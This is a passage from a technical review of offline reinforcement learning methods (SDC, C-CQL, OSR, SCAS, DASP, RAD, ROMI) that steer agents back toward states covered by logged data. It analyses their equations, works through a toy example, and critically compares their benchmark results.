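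Comparing SDC with plain CQL would isolate the effect of the correction if everything else were equal. In Zhang and colleagues' results, SDC scores a total of 725.9 across twelve locomotion datasets and CQL scores 628.4, a lead of about eight points per dataset. Mao and colleagues re-implemented SDC on version 2 of the D4RL data and reported totals of 714.6 for SDC and 708.9 for CQL, a lead of half a point per dataset. SDC's total hardly changed, while CQL's rose by 80 points. Most of the original lead may therefore come from the data version or the implementation of CQL.

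Results on AntMaze, where a simulated ant must find its way through a maze, support the correction more strongly. The variational paper by Jiang and colleagues lists average scores of 48.2 for SDC and 36.3 for CQL over six datasets, although CQL scored higher on two of them. None of these benchmark runs included a push or added noise, though later disturbance tests of SDC did.

### Reward at the perturbed state

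Returning to the data can reduce reward. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) object in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SDC forces the agent back mechanically and ignores the reward available at the perturbed state. In the running example, suppose that larger actions use more energy and so earn less reward. At 1.1, the action −0.7 would then earn more than −0.82 and still lead to a covered state, yet SDC pushes the policy toward −0.82.

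Their remedy, C-CQL, moves the correction from the policy's loss into the critic's. It uses an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one given state to another:

I(a | s, s′) = π_β(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, π_β).

Here π_β is the behavior policy, and the denominator is the probability of reaching s′ from s under that policy. C-CQL perturbs s but keeps the logged next state s′, then uses the inverse model to find an action that leads from ŝ to s′. In the example, an accurate inverse model would return −0.82 for the pair 1.1 and 0.5. The critic's loss includes the penalty

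α · (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the inverse model's actions),

with both averages taken over logged and perturbed states. This raises the value of the returning action without requiring the policy to take it. The policy maximizes Q at the perturbed states too, so it can choose another action if the critic assigns that action a higher value. C-CQL also has only one penalty weight to tune, where SDC combines a separate constraint with CQL's penalty.

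At unperturbed states, averaging the inverse model's actions over the possible next states gives back the behavior policy, so the penalty is the same as CQL's. For perturbed states, Jiang and colleagues prove that matching the inverse model's actions is approximately equivalent to minimizing

EM(P(s′ | s, π_β), P(s′ | ŝ, π)) − E[R(ŝ, a)].

The first term is the earth mover's distance between two distributions of next states, which is the least average distance probability must travel to turn one into the other. The second is the immediate reward at the perturbed state. This trade-off is called "aggressive SDC".

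The proof assumes that next-state probabilities change continuously with the state, and that under the behavior policy every next state has some chance of following every state. The second assumption fails in a deterministic system like the running example, where each logged state has exactly one successor. The reward term also covers only one step, so the result does not account for an action that pays off later. C-CQL has no reward data for perturbed states and fits the critic to rewards only at the original logged states, so any preference for rewarding actions at ŝ depends on how well the critic generalizes from nearby logged states.

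C-CQL averaged 79.6 on fifteen D4RL datasets, compared with 70.2 for SDC and 66.5 for CQL. Nearly four-fifths of its lead over SDC came from two datasets, Hopper medium-replay (101.2 against 48.2) and Walker2d medium-replay (87.8 against 30.3). Jiang and colleagues copied the SDC and CQL scores from Zhang and colleagues rather than rerunning those methods. On the same two datasets, plain CQL scored 88.7 and 81.8 in the later variational paper, compared with 48.6 and 26.7 in the copied results. Much of C-CQL's apparent advantage may therefore come from differences in data or code rather than from its use of reward at perturbed states.

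## Learning which action leads back to the data

SDC has to predict a whole next state to correct one action. For a robot with a camera, the next state is an image, while the action may be only a few motor commands. *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) introduces Out-of-sample State Recovery (OSR), which skips this prediction and directly learns the action that leads back to the data. Like C-CQL, OSR relies on an inverse dynamics model.

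### How OSR trains a policy

Like SDC, OSR perturbs each logged state s to get ŝ = s + βε. It leaves the rest of the transition as it was. The altered transitions (ŝ, a, r, s′) join the originals in an enlarged dataset. On this dataset, OSR trains a network I to predict the action from the two states. Writing s̃ for a first state that may or may not carry noise, the policy's loss is

L(π) = −E[Q(s̃, a)] + λ · E[KL(I(· | s̃, s′) ‖ π(· | s̃))].

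The first term favors actions with high estimated values. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, to pull the policy toward the inverse model's action. If both are Gaussian, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the divergence for each coordinate of the action is

log(σ_π / σ_I) + (σ_I² + (μ_I − μ_π)²) / (2σ_π²) − 1/2.

(The paper prints the ratio inside the logarithm upside down.) The critic trains on the original logged data with CQL's penalty. Only the policy runs at deployment.

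A variant, OSR-v, moves the correction into the critic. Its penalty has the same form as C-CQL's. Jiang and colleagues prove that minimizing the penalty approximately lowers the values of the states the policy reaches from ŝ and raises those of the logged next states. For rewards between −1 and 1, the approximation error is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), where δ bounds how much the behavior policy's next-state probabilities change between s and ŝ. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200δ and no value can exceed 100, so the bound is useful only when δ is far below one half.

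### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem concerns an exact inverse model. Jiang and colleagues average its actions at ŝ over the next states that followed s, and claim that matching this average gives the same policy as minimizing

KL(P(s′ | s, π_β) ‖ P(s′ | ŝ, π)).

From the perturbed state, the policy would then reach the states that the behavior policy reached from the original one. The proof makes the same assumptions about the behavior policy as C-CQL's proof, with next-state probabilities changing by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ from s to ŝ. It also assumes that the learned policy gives every action some minimum probability.

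The argument depends mainly on the assumption of gradual change. Substituting the formula for the inverse model shows that the averaged target is π_β(a | ŝ), the behavior policy's own action distribution at ŝ, to within the same factor. The assumption also guarantees that these actions lead to nearly the same next states as at s. OSR therefore copies a policy that is already assumed to recover. In their supplement, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real behavior policies may not be this smooth.

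The supplement also discusses a difference between the theorem, which averages the inverse model over next states before computing the divergence, and the code, which computes the divergence for one logged next state at a time. The two losses differ only by a term that does not involve π, so the same policy minimizes both. A more serious difference, which the supplement leaves out, is that the code never trains on the action that would lead from ŝ to s′.

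### The unchanged label

In the running example, noise may turn the logged transition (1, −0.7, 0.5) into (1.1, −0.7, 0.5), but the action that leads from 1.1 to 0.5 is −0.82. More data from the same controller would not help, because every logged action is −1.4 times the next state. A network can therefore predict the action perfectly from s′ and ignore ŝ. Such a network outputs −0.7 for the pair 1.1 and 0.5.

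A log with varied behavior is more informative. Suppose the logged action is −0.7s + η, where η is random with standard deviation τ. Every logged transition still satisfies a = s′ − 1.2s, so the best prediction is

E[a | ŝ, s′] = s′ − 1.2 · E[s | ŝ, s′].

The correct action is s′ − 1.2ŝ. The regression finds it only if its best guess for the original state s is ŝ itself. There are two clues to s. One is ŝ, with error variance β². The other is 2s′, which equals s + 2η and so has error variance 4τ². If the noise is small compared with the spread of the logged states, a linear fit weights the clues by their precision:

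E[s | ŝ, s′] ≈ wŝ + (1 − w) · 2s′, with w = 4τ² / (4τ² + β²).

For the pair 1.1 and 0.5, the predicted action is then −0.7 − 0.12w:

| Variation in logged actions, τ | w | Predicted action | Next state from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.70 | 0.62 |
| β/2 | 0.50 | −0.76 | 0.56 |
| β | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.52 |
| 5β | 0.99 | −0.82 | 0.50 |

So the inverse model learns the right correction when the logged actions vary several times as much as the added noise. But the results in the table rely on a linear fit that extrapolates past the edge of the data. If the logged states still end at 1, a network flexible enough to fit the enlarged dataset exactly will never estimate the original state to be above 1, and its action for a next state of 0.5 will never be more negative than −0.7.

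Even the linear fit fails in directions where the logged states never vary. For example, an operator might always drive a robot exactly along the center line of a corridor. The noise shifts the robot's recorded position 10 centimeters sideways, but the logged steering command and next position are unrelated to that shift. The best prediction therefore ignores the shift, and the robot continues parallel to the line. To learn the correction, the network would need real transitions that start off the line, which the log lacks.

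Even a good inverse model leaves a further problem, because the policy receives ŝ but not s′. The policy therefore learns the inverse model's output averaged over all the next states paired with ŝ. If the inverse model fits the enlarged dataset exactly, this average is just the distribution of logged actions paired with ŝ. Behavior cloning, which trains a policy to imitate logged actions by supervised learning, has the same target when its input states carry the same noise. Any advantage of OSR's correction term over noisy cloning would then have to come from imperfect fitting.

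An ablation in the supplement is consistent with this. Averaged over the medium-expert logs of the three locomotion robots, the scores were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| CQL | 90.7 |
| CQL and cloning | 100.6 |
| CQL and cloning on noisy states | 104.1 |
| OSR without noise | 104.7 |
| OSR | 107.4 |

Cloning on noisy states achieved four-fifths of OSR's gain over CQL without an inverse model. CQL's conservative penalty mattered far more than the inverse model, since the average fell to 60.5 when Jiang and colleagues removed the penalty from OSR.

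### Benchmark results

On the D4RL benchmark, Jiang and colleagues report these averages:

| Method | Locomotion (15 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 66.5 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 68.9 | 63.0 |
| SDC | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| OSR | 76.7 | 64.3 |
| OSR-v | 78.9 | 63.4 |

The OSR paper copied some of its baseline scores from the papers on SDC and on RAMBO, a method that trains a policy inside an adversarial model. About 70% of OSR's lead over CQL on locomotion comes from the medium-replay logs of Hopper and Walker2d, where the copied CQL scores are the same low scores that also inflated C-CQL's lead.

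When Mao and colleagues ran OSR themselves, it scored a total of 606.7 on twelve locomotion datasets, compared with 708.9 for CQL. OSR's scores in the original paper total 830.1 on the same datasets. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because OSR is very sensitive to the size of the noise. On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, with λ = 0.5, its score dropped from 112.9 at β = 0.001 to 17.1 at β = 0.01.

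The noise therefore has to be tiny. For HalfCheetah, Jiang and colleagues used a β of 0.001 to 0.003, although the robot's starting coordinates vary by 0.1 in either direction. The data probably still cover most perturbed states, so OSR trains mainly on small deviations. In Jiang and colleagues' disturbance tests, OSR lost less of its score than CQL in most cases, but a Walker2d did not recover after 100 random actions. They conclude that neither OSR nor SDC can bring an agent back from far outside the data.

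### Following the density gradient

OSR's policy has no familiarity score, so it cannot switch to a different behavior when it leaves the data. *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) adds such a switch to a robot arm whose main policy imitates human demonstrations. When the estimated density of the demonstrations is low, a recovery policy takes over and moves the arm toward higher density.

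The slope of a density is a direction in state space, and the robot needs an action. Reichlin and colleagues connect the two with an encoder E that turns each camera image into a point in three dimensions, trained so that

E(s′) = E(s) + a.

The arm's actions are displacements of its gripper, so the encoder in effect learns the gripper's position, and any direction in the encoded space is also an action. The encoder was trained on 1,741 steps, collected separately from the demonstrations, in which the arm moved as evenly as possible through the workspace. Unlike OSR's inverse model, it was therefore trained on positions that the demonstrations never reach.

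A second network estimates the density ρ of gripper positions in the demonstrations, given the trial's first image, which shows where the object is, and whether the gripper is open. The arm then executes

ρ̄ · π(s) + (1 − ρ̄) · η∇ρ(E(s)), with ρ̄ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ρ + ε)/τ)).

With the printed settings, ε = 2 and τ = 0.5, the imitating policy would keep 98% of the weight even at zero density, so the robot presumably used the log density, which can be negative. Using the log density would also prevent the recovery action from fading with distance. The slope of a Gaussian density is over 30,000 times smaller at five standard deviations from the peak than at one, while the slope of the log density is five times larger.

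Reichlin and colleagues tested the method on a real arm, with these success rates:

| Task | Imitation alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and drop it in a bin | 25% | 55% |
| Same task, training actions shifted by one step | 0% | 50% |
| Same task, gripper displaced at the start | 10% | 70% |
| Push an object to a target | 20% | 25% |

The first row compares 5 successes in 20 trials with 11 in 20, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in ten. The displacement test is the most direct test of recovery. Reichlin and colleagues placed the object where imitation alone could complete the task, then moved the gripper in a random direction before the policy started. They report that the arm always returned to the states covered by the data, but they give no distances. Because the density depends on the trial's first image, it would presumably point to the wrong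 place if someone moved the object later.

The encoder also requires a system whose state doesn't change when the action is zero. In the running example, the encoder would have to satisfy E(1.2s + a) = E(s) + a. Setting s = 0 shows that E can only be the state plus a constant, and the equation then requires 1.2s = s, which holds only at s = 0. Following the slope anyway can move the state away from the data. At 1.1, the action −0.1 points toward the data, but the next state is 1.2 × 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.22.

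### Correcting a finished policy with CDSA

CDSA, the score-matching method of Liu and colleagues, deals with such drift by passing the desired change of state through an inverse dynamics model. It leaves the trained policy alone and adjusts its action a₀ at test time:

a = a₀ + K₁ · g(s, a₀) + K₂ · I(s, s + h(s, a₀)).

Here g and h are the score networks for the action and the state. Liu and colleagues considered differentiating the density through a forward model, but found the inverse model more stable. They train the inverse model on logged transitions without added noise, so its labels are correct, but it still has to extrapolate in unfamiliar states.

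CDSA adds the inverse model's action to a₀ instead of replacing a₀ with it, which causes a different error. Suppose the density is flat and h is zero at s = 0.5 in the running example. An exact inverse model returns −0.1, the action that holds the state at 0.5, and CDSA adds a multiple of it to a₀ even though nothing needs correcting.

Liu and colleagues chose K₁ and K₂ separately for each dataset, with K₂ ranging from 0.001 to 1. They concede that this is difficult, and a practitioner who has only logged data cannot test values in a simulator. On Hopper's medium dataset both were 0.001. The inverse model's output resembles a logged action, so its term added roughly a thousandth of an action.

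They applied CDSA to policies from two offline methods, IQL and POR:

| Policy | Locomotion (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| IQL with CDSA | 61.9 | 68.5 |
| POR | 61.6 | 79.6 |
| POR with CDSA | 65.1 | 83.2 |

More than half of each locomotion gain came from one dataset, Hopper's random log. A map experiment gives more direct evidence about which states the agent visits. Liu and colleagues trained CDSA on trajectories that avoided rivers, mountains and ice, then applied it to a policy that took shortcuts through them. The corrected agent avoided them all, including in two new tasks on the same map, without retraining.

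### Recovery in newer robot policies

Many recent manipulation robots use diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. According to *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), these policies generally rely on demonstrations that cover enough states, rather than on a mechanism for detecting or correcting departures from those states. The paper proposes having a human take over when the robot gets into trouble, which also yields new data from the states where it failed.

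Other work computes a new action for the unfamiliar state instead of keeping the original label. *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025) does this for a robot hand turning a screwdriver or a valve. A diffusion model trained on task executions first maps the unfamiliar state to a covered one. A planner then chooses which fingers should make contact and computes a trajectory to that target. The mapping must depend on the current state, because an arbitrary covered state may be hard to reach. Unlike OSR's single corrective action, the trajectory can take many steps.

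The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes two more sources of corrective labels. One is a generative world model that perturbs successful demonstrations and produces a correction for each failure, with filters that discard physically implausible results. The other is an expert teacher that labels the states the learner visits, as in the setting where the bound on mistakes grows only as Hε. Collecting the teacher's labels requires running the learner, so training is no longer offline.

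Jiang and colleagues have themselves moved on from OSR's fixed next-state targets to the variational method that steers toward denser data.

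## Choosing which covered states to return to

SDC and OSR both steer the policy toward the states that usually came next in the log. Those are good targets if a competent controller produced the log, but if the controller was poor, the robot may already be tipping over in them. Returning there would bring the robot back within the data but leave it about to fall. A better target would favor logged next states that led, or could lead, to good outcomes.

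### Weighting the target by value

Mao and colleagues' method, SCAS (for state correction and action suppression), keeps SDC's perturbed states but changes the recovery target. Let N(s′ | s) be the distribution of next states that followed s in the log. At each logged state, SCAS looks for the distribution N* that maximizes

α · E[V(s′)] − KL(N*(· | s) ‖ N(· | s)), with s′ drawn from N*.

The first term favors next states of high value. The second penalizes departures from the log, and it becomes infinite if N* gives any probability to a next state that never followed s. The solution is

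N*(s′ | s) = N(s′ | s) · exp(αV(s′)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, take any other candidate distribution Ñ. Rearranging the objective gives log Z(s) − KL(Ñ ‖ N*), which is largest when Ñ equals N*.

Suppose two next states followed s in the log, a common one with value 1.0 and a rare one with value 1.5:

| α | Common, value 1.0 | Rare, value 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
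| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

At α = 0, the target is the same as SDC's. At α = 5, which Mao and colleagues use throughout, the odds of the rare next state rise by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. The effect of α depends on the units of reward, since multiplying every reward by ten changes the target in the same way as multiplying α by ten.

### How the transition model drops out

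SCAS trains the policy so that, from the perturbed state ŝ, the predicted next states match N*. It minimizes

KL(N*(· | s) ‖ M(· | ŝ, π(ŝ))),

where M is the dynamics model. SDC needed a second model, the conditional autoencoder U, to generate target states. SCAS doesn't, for a reason that becomes clear when one writes the divergence out. One part of it, the average of log N*, doesn't involve the policy. The other part is an average of −log M over N*, and substituting the formula for N* turns it into an average over N:

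−E[exp(αV(s′)) / Z(s) · log M(s′ | ŝ, π(ŝ))], with s′ drawn from N(· | s).

A logged transition from s to s′ is a sample from N, so SCAS can draw transitions from the log and weight them without modeling N or N*.

Z(s) is still hard to compute, so Mao and colleagues replace it with exp(αV(s)). Each transition then has the weight

w = exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))),

which is large when the logged step led somewhere better. They justify the replacement by stability, and point out that a factor depending only on s changes how much each state counts, not the target at that state. In a continuous state space it does more than this. Almost no exact state appears twice in the log, so N(· | s) is a single point, Z(s) equals exp(αV(s′)), and with the exact Z(s) every weight would be 1. Value would have no influence at all. With the replacement, transitions from neighboring states get different weights, and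 because one network has to fit them all, the steps that led somewhere better pull harder.

### The practical loss

Mao and colleagues use a deterministic policy and a deterministic dynamics model that predicts a single next state. If the model's errors are Gaussian with a fixed variance, then −log M is a squared distance plus a constant, and the policy's loss is

L(π) = −(1 − λ) · E[Q(s, π(s))] + λ · E[w · ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²].

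The value term uses a normalized Q, λ is 0.25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003. The weights w are capped at 50. The paper's printed objective omits the minus sign that the Gaussian log-likelihood puts on the last term, the squared error. Maximizing the objective as printed would train the policy to land as far as possible from the logged next states, so anyone implementing SCAS from the equations needs to restore the sign.

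The squared error also gives up something that the derivation had. Minimizing it leads to the weighted mean of the logged next states, which need not be a logged state itself. Put the common next state of the example at position 0 and the rare one at position 1. At α = 5 the best predicted next state is 0.58, between the two. If an obstacle stands there, the policy aims for the obstacle. A larger α moves the compromise toward the better state, to 0.94 at α = 10. (The ceiling would interfere here. If V(s) is 1.0, the rare transition's weight falls from 148 to 50, and the compromise moves back to 0.85.)

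In the running example, every state has only one logged successor, so the weights do not affect the target. SCAS therefore trains the policy to make the same correction as SDC, an action of −0.82 at 1.1. The two methods' targets differ only where the log contains different continuations from the same or similar states.

### Why the same term suppresses unlogged actions

SDC and OSR need CQL's conservative penalty to control OOD actions, but SCAS trains its critics without that penalty. The intuition is that an unlogged action usually leads to a next state that didn't follow the current state s in the log, so the correction term already penalizes the action.

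Mao and colleagues prove two propositions about this, both for unperturbed states (ŝ = s) and for problems small enough that a table can hold every state and action. Proposition 1 assumes a deterministic environment. The correction term is then at its best for the policy

π*(a | s) = π_β(a | s) · exp(αV(M(s, a))) / Z(s).

An action that the behavior policy never took keeps a probability of zero. π* minimizes the divergence because its next states follow N* exactly, which makes the divergence zero. But π* may not be the only policy with zero divergence, since a policy could replace a logged action with an unlogged one if both lead to the same next state.

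Proposition 2 allows random outcomes, and its proof rules out this swap by assuming that the dynamics model M consists of the transition frequencies observed in the log, with zero for every transition that the log does not contain. Under M, an unlogged action therefore never leads to a logged next state. If a policy gives any probability to unlogged actions, dividing that probability evenly among the logged actions instead raises the predicted probability of at least one logged next state and lowers none, so the best policy can't use unlogged actions.

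A neural dynamics model breaks the assumption because it predicts a next state for any action. In the running example, the unlogged action 1.4 at s = 0.5 leads to state 2, while the logged next state is 0.25, so the correct model gives a squared error of 3.06. The linear model fitted to that log earlier predicts about −0.16, which gives an error of only 0.17. With the linear model, a much smaller overestimate by the critic is enough for the policy to take the action. The propositions therefore explain why the term should tend to suppress unlogged actions, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so with networks.

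Mao and colleagues compared the critics' estimates during training for SCAS, SCAS without its correction term (λ = 0), and SDC and OSR without the CQL penalty. SCAS's estimates stayed close to the returns its policy earned over 1,000 episodes, while those of the other three diverged early. The λ = 0 run is the most useful comparison because it differs from SCAS only in the correction term, which shows that the term prevented divergence. It is less clear why SDC's term did not. One possible reason is that SDC's MMD levels off for distant next states, while a squared error keeps growing.

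### Benchmark results for SCAS

With a single set of hyperparameters for all datasets, SCAS had the highest total scores on D4RL:

| Method | Locomotion (12 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 708.9 | 218.0 | 250 |
| IQL | 718.8 | 392.4 | 100 |
| OSR | 606.7 | 185.2 | 300 |
| SDC | 714.6 | 289.2 | 420 |
| SCAS | 810.1 | 410.8 | 140 |

The OSR scores come from the rerun that fell far short of OSR's published results, so the comparison with SDC is more informative. SCAS leads SDC by 95 points on locomotion, and about 83 of those points come from the four Hopper datasets. On every Walker2d dataset, the two methods are within about a point. SCAS also leads SDC on AntMaze, but IQL achieves most of that lead without any state correction.

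An ablation that changes only the value weighting gives better evidence for it. Setting α to 0 turns SCAS into plain correction toward logged next states, and on four AntMaze tasks the learning curves were clearly lower than at α = 5. The curves were also lower at α = 10, which Mao and colleagues attribute to a noisier training signal. They also tried λ = 1, which removes the Q-term from the policy's loss. The policy still did well on most tasks, so the weights alone must provide much of the information about which behavior is good.

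Mao and colleagues' HalfCheetah plot of visited states also contains a region of low-value logged states, which SCAS's policy rarely visited. Value weighting should produce this pattern, although the plot has no α = 0 policy for comparison. Mao and colleagues also tested SCAS with disturbances and with part of a maze missing from the data.

The weaker results come from adding SCAS's term to other algorithms. The totals below cover nine locomotion datasets, on which SCAS alone scores 764.9:

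| Base algorithm | Alone | With SCAS's term |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 678.4 | 755.5 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 730.3 |
| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 693.2 |

Each total rose, but none reached that of SCAS alone. TD3+BC improved only on the three Hopper datasets and got worse on the other six. Mao and colleagues suspect that using two mechanisms against OOD actions makes the policy too conservative. Another of their results fits this. When they let λ drop to 0.025 on datasets where that helped, the score on HalfCheetah's medium dataset rose from 46.6 to 58.5, evidently because the standard setting holds the policy too close to mediocre data.

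### Returning to dense regions instead

Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), the variational method by Jiang and colleagues, has no particular next state as its target. From a perturbed state, the policy maximizes

E[log d_D(s′)], with a drawn from π at ŝ and s′ from the dynamics.

Any next state will do if the log is dense enough around it, which avoids SDC's strict matching.

The objective requires both a prediction of s′ and a density for it, and DASP gets both from one model. An encoder q₁(z | s′) compresses the next state into a code, a second encoder q₂(z | s, a) tries to predict that code from the state and action, and a decoder p(s′ | z) reconstructs the next state. Training maximizes

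E[log p(s′ | z)] − KL(q₂(z | s, a) ‖ p(z)) − KL(q₁(z | s′) ‖ q₂(z | s, a)).

If q₂ equals the average of q₁ over the possible next states, the two penalties add up, on average, to the single penalty of an ordinary variational autoencoder, so the expression is still a lower bound on the average log density. After training, q₂ and the decoder together act as a dynamics model, and the bound scores the next state they predict. The policy then maximizes

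E[Q(s, a)] + κ · E[R(ŝ, a)],

where R is the score after clipping. The clipping is there so that the policy seeks enough density and not the maximum. The published equations have a sign problem here too. They define R as the clipped loss of the density model, and since a low loss means a high density, maximizing R would drive the policy toward sparse data. The conference version by Jiang and colleagues (2026) corrects one of the divergence terms but leaves this as it was. The code probably has the right sign, because the paper reports values of exp(R) below 1, which are possible only if R is negative.

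A state's density in the data doesn't show how good the state is. In the earlier example with next states valued at 1.0 and 1.5, suppose the log is nine times denser at the worse state. The density term is then higher for that state by κ · ln 9, or about 2.2κ. If the critic's estimates for the two actions differ by 0.5, the policy chooses the better state only when κ is below about 0.23. If both densities are above the clipping threshold, the density term is the same for both states, and the choice depends only on the critic's estimates.

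DASP's average scores on D4RL are higher than those of SCAS on locomotion and the same on AntMaze:

| Method | Locomotion (15 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| SDC | 70.2 | 48.2 |
| SCAS | 76.3 | 68.5 |
| RORL | 85.7 | 65.1 |
| OSR-10, a variant of OSR | 86.2 | 64.3 |
| DASP | 89.0 | 68.6 |

DASP's lead over SCAS on locomotion is weak evidence about whether to choose states by density or by value. Jiang and colleagues built DASP on the code of RORL, an ensemble method, and trained it with ten critics, while SCAS uses four. They also set κ and the noise separately for each robot. RORL alone scores 85.7, so a fair estimate is that the density term adds about three points.

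Even that may overstate DASP's gain. With κ = 0.01, its scores on the three medium datasets are within a point of RORL's. On Walker2d, the score is 108.6 at κ = 0.05, falls to 100.0 at 0.1, and rises to 104.7 at 0.5. The dip has no obvious cause, so the differences are probably partly noise, and choosing the best κ for each robot would make some of that noise look like improvement.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the density score separates good actions from bad ones. At logged HalfCheetah states, the actions of a well-trained policy averaged 0.64 and random actions 0.38. With the true dynamics, the averages were almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.37. These two kinds of action are easy to separate, and the check did not cover perturbed states. Mixtures of expert and random data, where the usual next state is often a bad target, are a harder test. DASP scored higher on them than SDC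 and OSR for all three robots.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited far from the data, where every available action leads to a state of low density. The score no longer distinguishes between actions there, and the guidance amounts to a random walk. They criticize SCAS for depending on an accurate prediction of the next state, especially when outcomes are random. DASP's score also depends on a learned prediction, though its model can represent several possible outcomes.

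### Retrieving a good state at deployment

Both methods determine the policy's corrections during training, and each correction lasts one step. *RAD* (2026) instead selects a target while the agent is running and plans several steps toward it. It is intended for an agent that starts in a state covered by neither the log nor any synthetic data added to it, so no training trajectory leads from that state to the goal.

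RAD keeps a database of states from high-return trajectories, each with the discounted return that the log recorded from that point on. At each decision it works as follows:

1. Find the stored states most similar to the current one, above a minimum similarity.
2. Look at the states that came after each of them in the log, up to a fixed horizon.
3. Keep those whose logged return is close to the highest found.
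4. Among these, pick the state with the longest remaining trajectory as the target.
5. Estimate how many steps it takes to get there.
6. Have a diffusion model generate a trajectory with the current state at the beginning and the target at the estimated step, then take the action it implies.

One variant, D-RAD, generates both states and actions, while another, DL-RAD, generates only states and infers the actions with an inverse dynamics model. Once the agent reaches the target, it is meant to follow the logged behavior from there.

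Several of these steps may be unreliable in unfamiliar states. For robots, RAD measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two state vectors, which ignores their length. A state with every joint angle and velocity doubled therefore has the maximum similarity of 1 to the original, although the robot may be about to fall. In navigation tasks, RAD uses ordinary distance, which avoids this problem. The step estimator is a classifier over a fixed range of step counts, so it always returns a number, even if no sequence of actions leads from the current state to the target.

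*RAD* reports returns on D4RL that match or exceed those of its baselines, which is only indirect evidence of recovery.

### What each method needs from its value estimates

SCAS is the method that depends most heavily on the critic. It computes V(s) as Q(s, π(s)), using the critic it is still training, and puts the result in an exponent, so the size of an error matters as well as the ranking. In the example, overestimating the common next state by 0.5 makes the two values equal and restores the logged probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Overestimating it by 1.0 reduces the better state's probability to less than 1%. SCAS limits this risk by evaluating V only at logged states, where the critic has data, and by including a correction term that discourages the unlogged actions whose values are least reliable. C-CQL, by contrast, needs values at the perturbed states.

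DASP's recovery term doesn't use value estimates, so errors in the critic can't distort which states count as a return to the data. Those errors can still harm the policy through the separate Q-term. This separation helps if a practitioner trusts the log's coverage more than the critic, but it also means the recovery target doesn't distinguish good dense regions from bad ones.

RAD ranks its targets by logged returns, which need no critic, although a learned return predictor guides its diffusion model. In DL-RAD, that predictor includes a learned value for the end of the plan. Because a logged return records only one outcome, it can overestimate or underestimate a state's value. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always gives 50. A state just before a winning gamble has a logged return of 100, so RAD ranks it above a state with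 a logged return of 50, even though the gamble's expected return is only 10. Logged returns can also be too low when the behavior policy reached a good state and then acted badly. In a maze that rewards only reaching the goal, every state on an unsuccessful trajectory has a return of zero, including those a few steps from the goal. A learned value function can assign these states a higher value if a successful trajectory passed through the same place.

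## Imagining paths that lead into the data

Perturbation methods teach only one-step corrections close to the data. A reverse dynamics model can supply longer ones. It predicts the previous state from an action and the state that the action led to, so a program can start at a covered state and work backward into states that the log does not contain. Read forward, every path imagined this way ends in the data. (OSR's inverse dynamics model predicts the action instead.)

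*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains why the direction of imagination should matter. Suppose the log contains a route from state A to the goal, and an unfamiliar state B is five steps away from A. A forward model that starts at A may imagine a path from A to B. If the critic overestimates B, the policy will learn to leave the data and go there. A reverse model that starts at A imagines a path from B to A. Overestimating B does little harm in this case, because the imagined data contains no route to B. A policy that ends up at B also has an example of how to get back.

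### How ROMI extends the log

Wang and colleagues' method, Reverse Offline Model-based Imagination (ROMI), has five steps:

1. Train a reverse model on the log to predict the state s and reward r from the next state s′ and the action a. Wang and colleagues train seven networks and keep the five that do best on held-out transitions.
2. Train a reverse action generator G(a | s′), a conditional variational autoencoder that produces varied actions like those that led to s′ in the log.
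3. Pick a logged state as the target. Draw an action from G and a previous state from the reverse model, make that state the new target, and repeat for one or five steps.
4. Fill a fraction η of each training batch with imagined transitions and the rest with logged ones.
5. Train an existing offline method on the mixture. Wang and colleagues use CQL and BCQ, which chooses only among actions that a generative model of the log proposes.

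η is 0.1 for most robots and between 0.3 and 0.7 in simple mazes. In the mazes and on Hopper, where the reverse model is accurate, uniformly random actions replace G.

Bayes' rule shows where the new states come from. If d(s, a) is the density of a state-action pair in the log, and d(s′, a) the density of an action together with the state it led to, then

p(s | s′, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · d(s, a) / d(s′, a).

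The right-hand side is zero for any state s missing from the log. A reverse model and generator that fitted the log exactly would therefore only recombine logged steps. ROMI reaches states missing from the log only when its networks extrapolate, or when random actions produce pairs (s′, a) that the log lacks.

### A rollout on the running example

In the running example, where the next state is 1.2s + a and the logged action is −0.7s, the backward path starts from the target 0.5. The log contains the transition from 1 to 0.5 with action −0.7, so the first step back reproduces that transition. No logged transition ends at 1, so the second step requires extrapolation.

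If both networks continue the logged pattern, they generate the action −1.4 at 2 and then −2.8 at 4. Both actions are correct, and a policy trained on them would get from 4 to the edge of the data in two steps.

But suppose the generator never goes below −0.7, the lowest action in the log. The reverse model can also fit this log perfectly while ignoring the action, by doubling the next state. The rollout then looks like this:

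| Target | Imagined action | Imagined previous state | True next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 4 | 4.1 |

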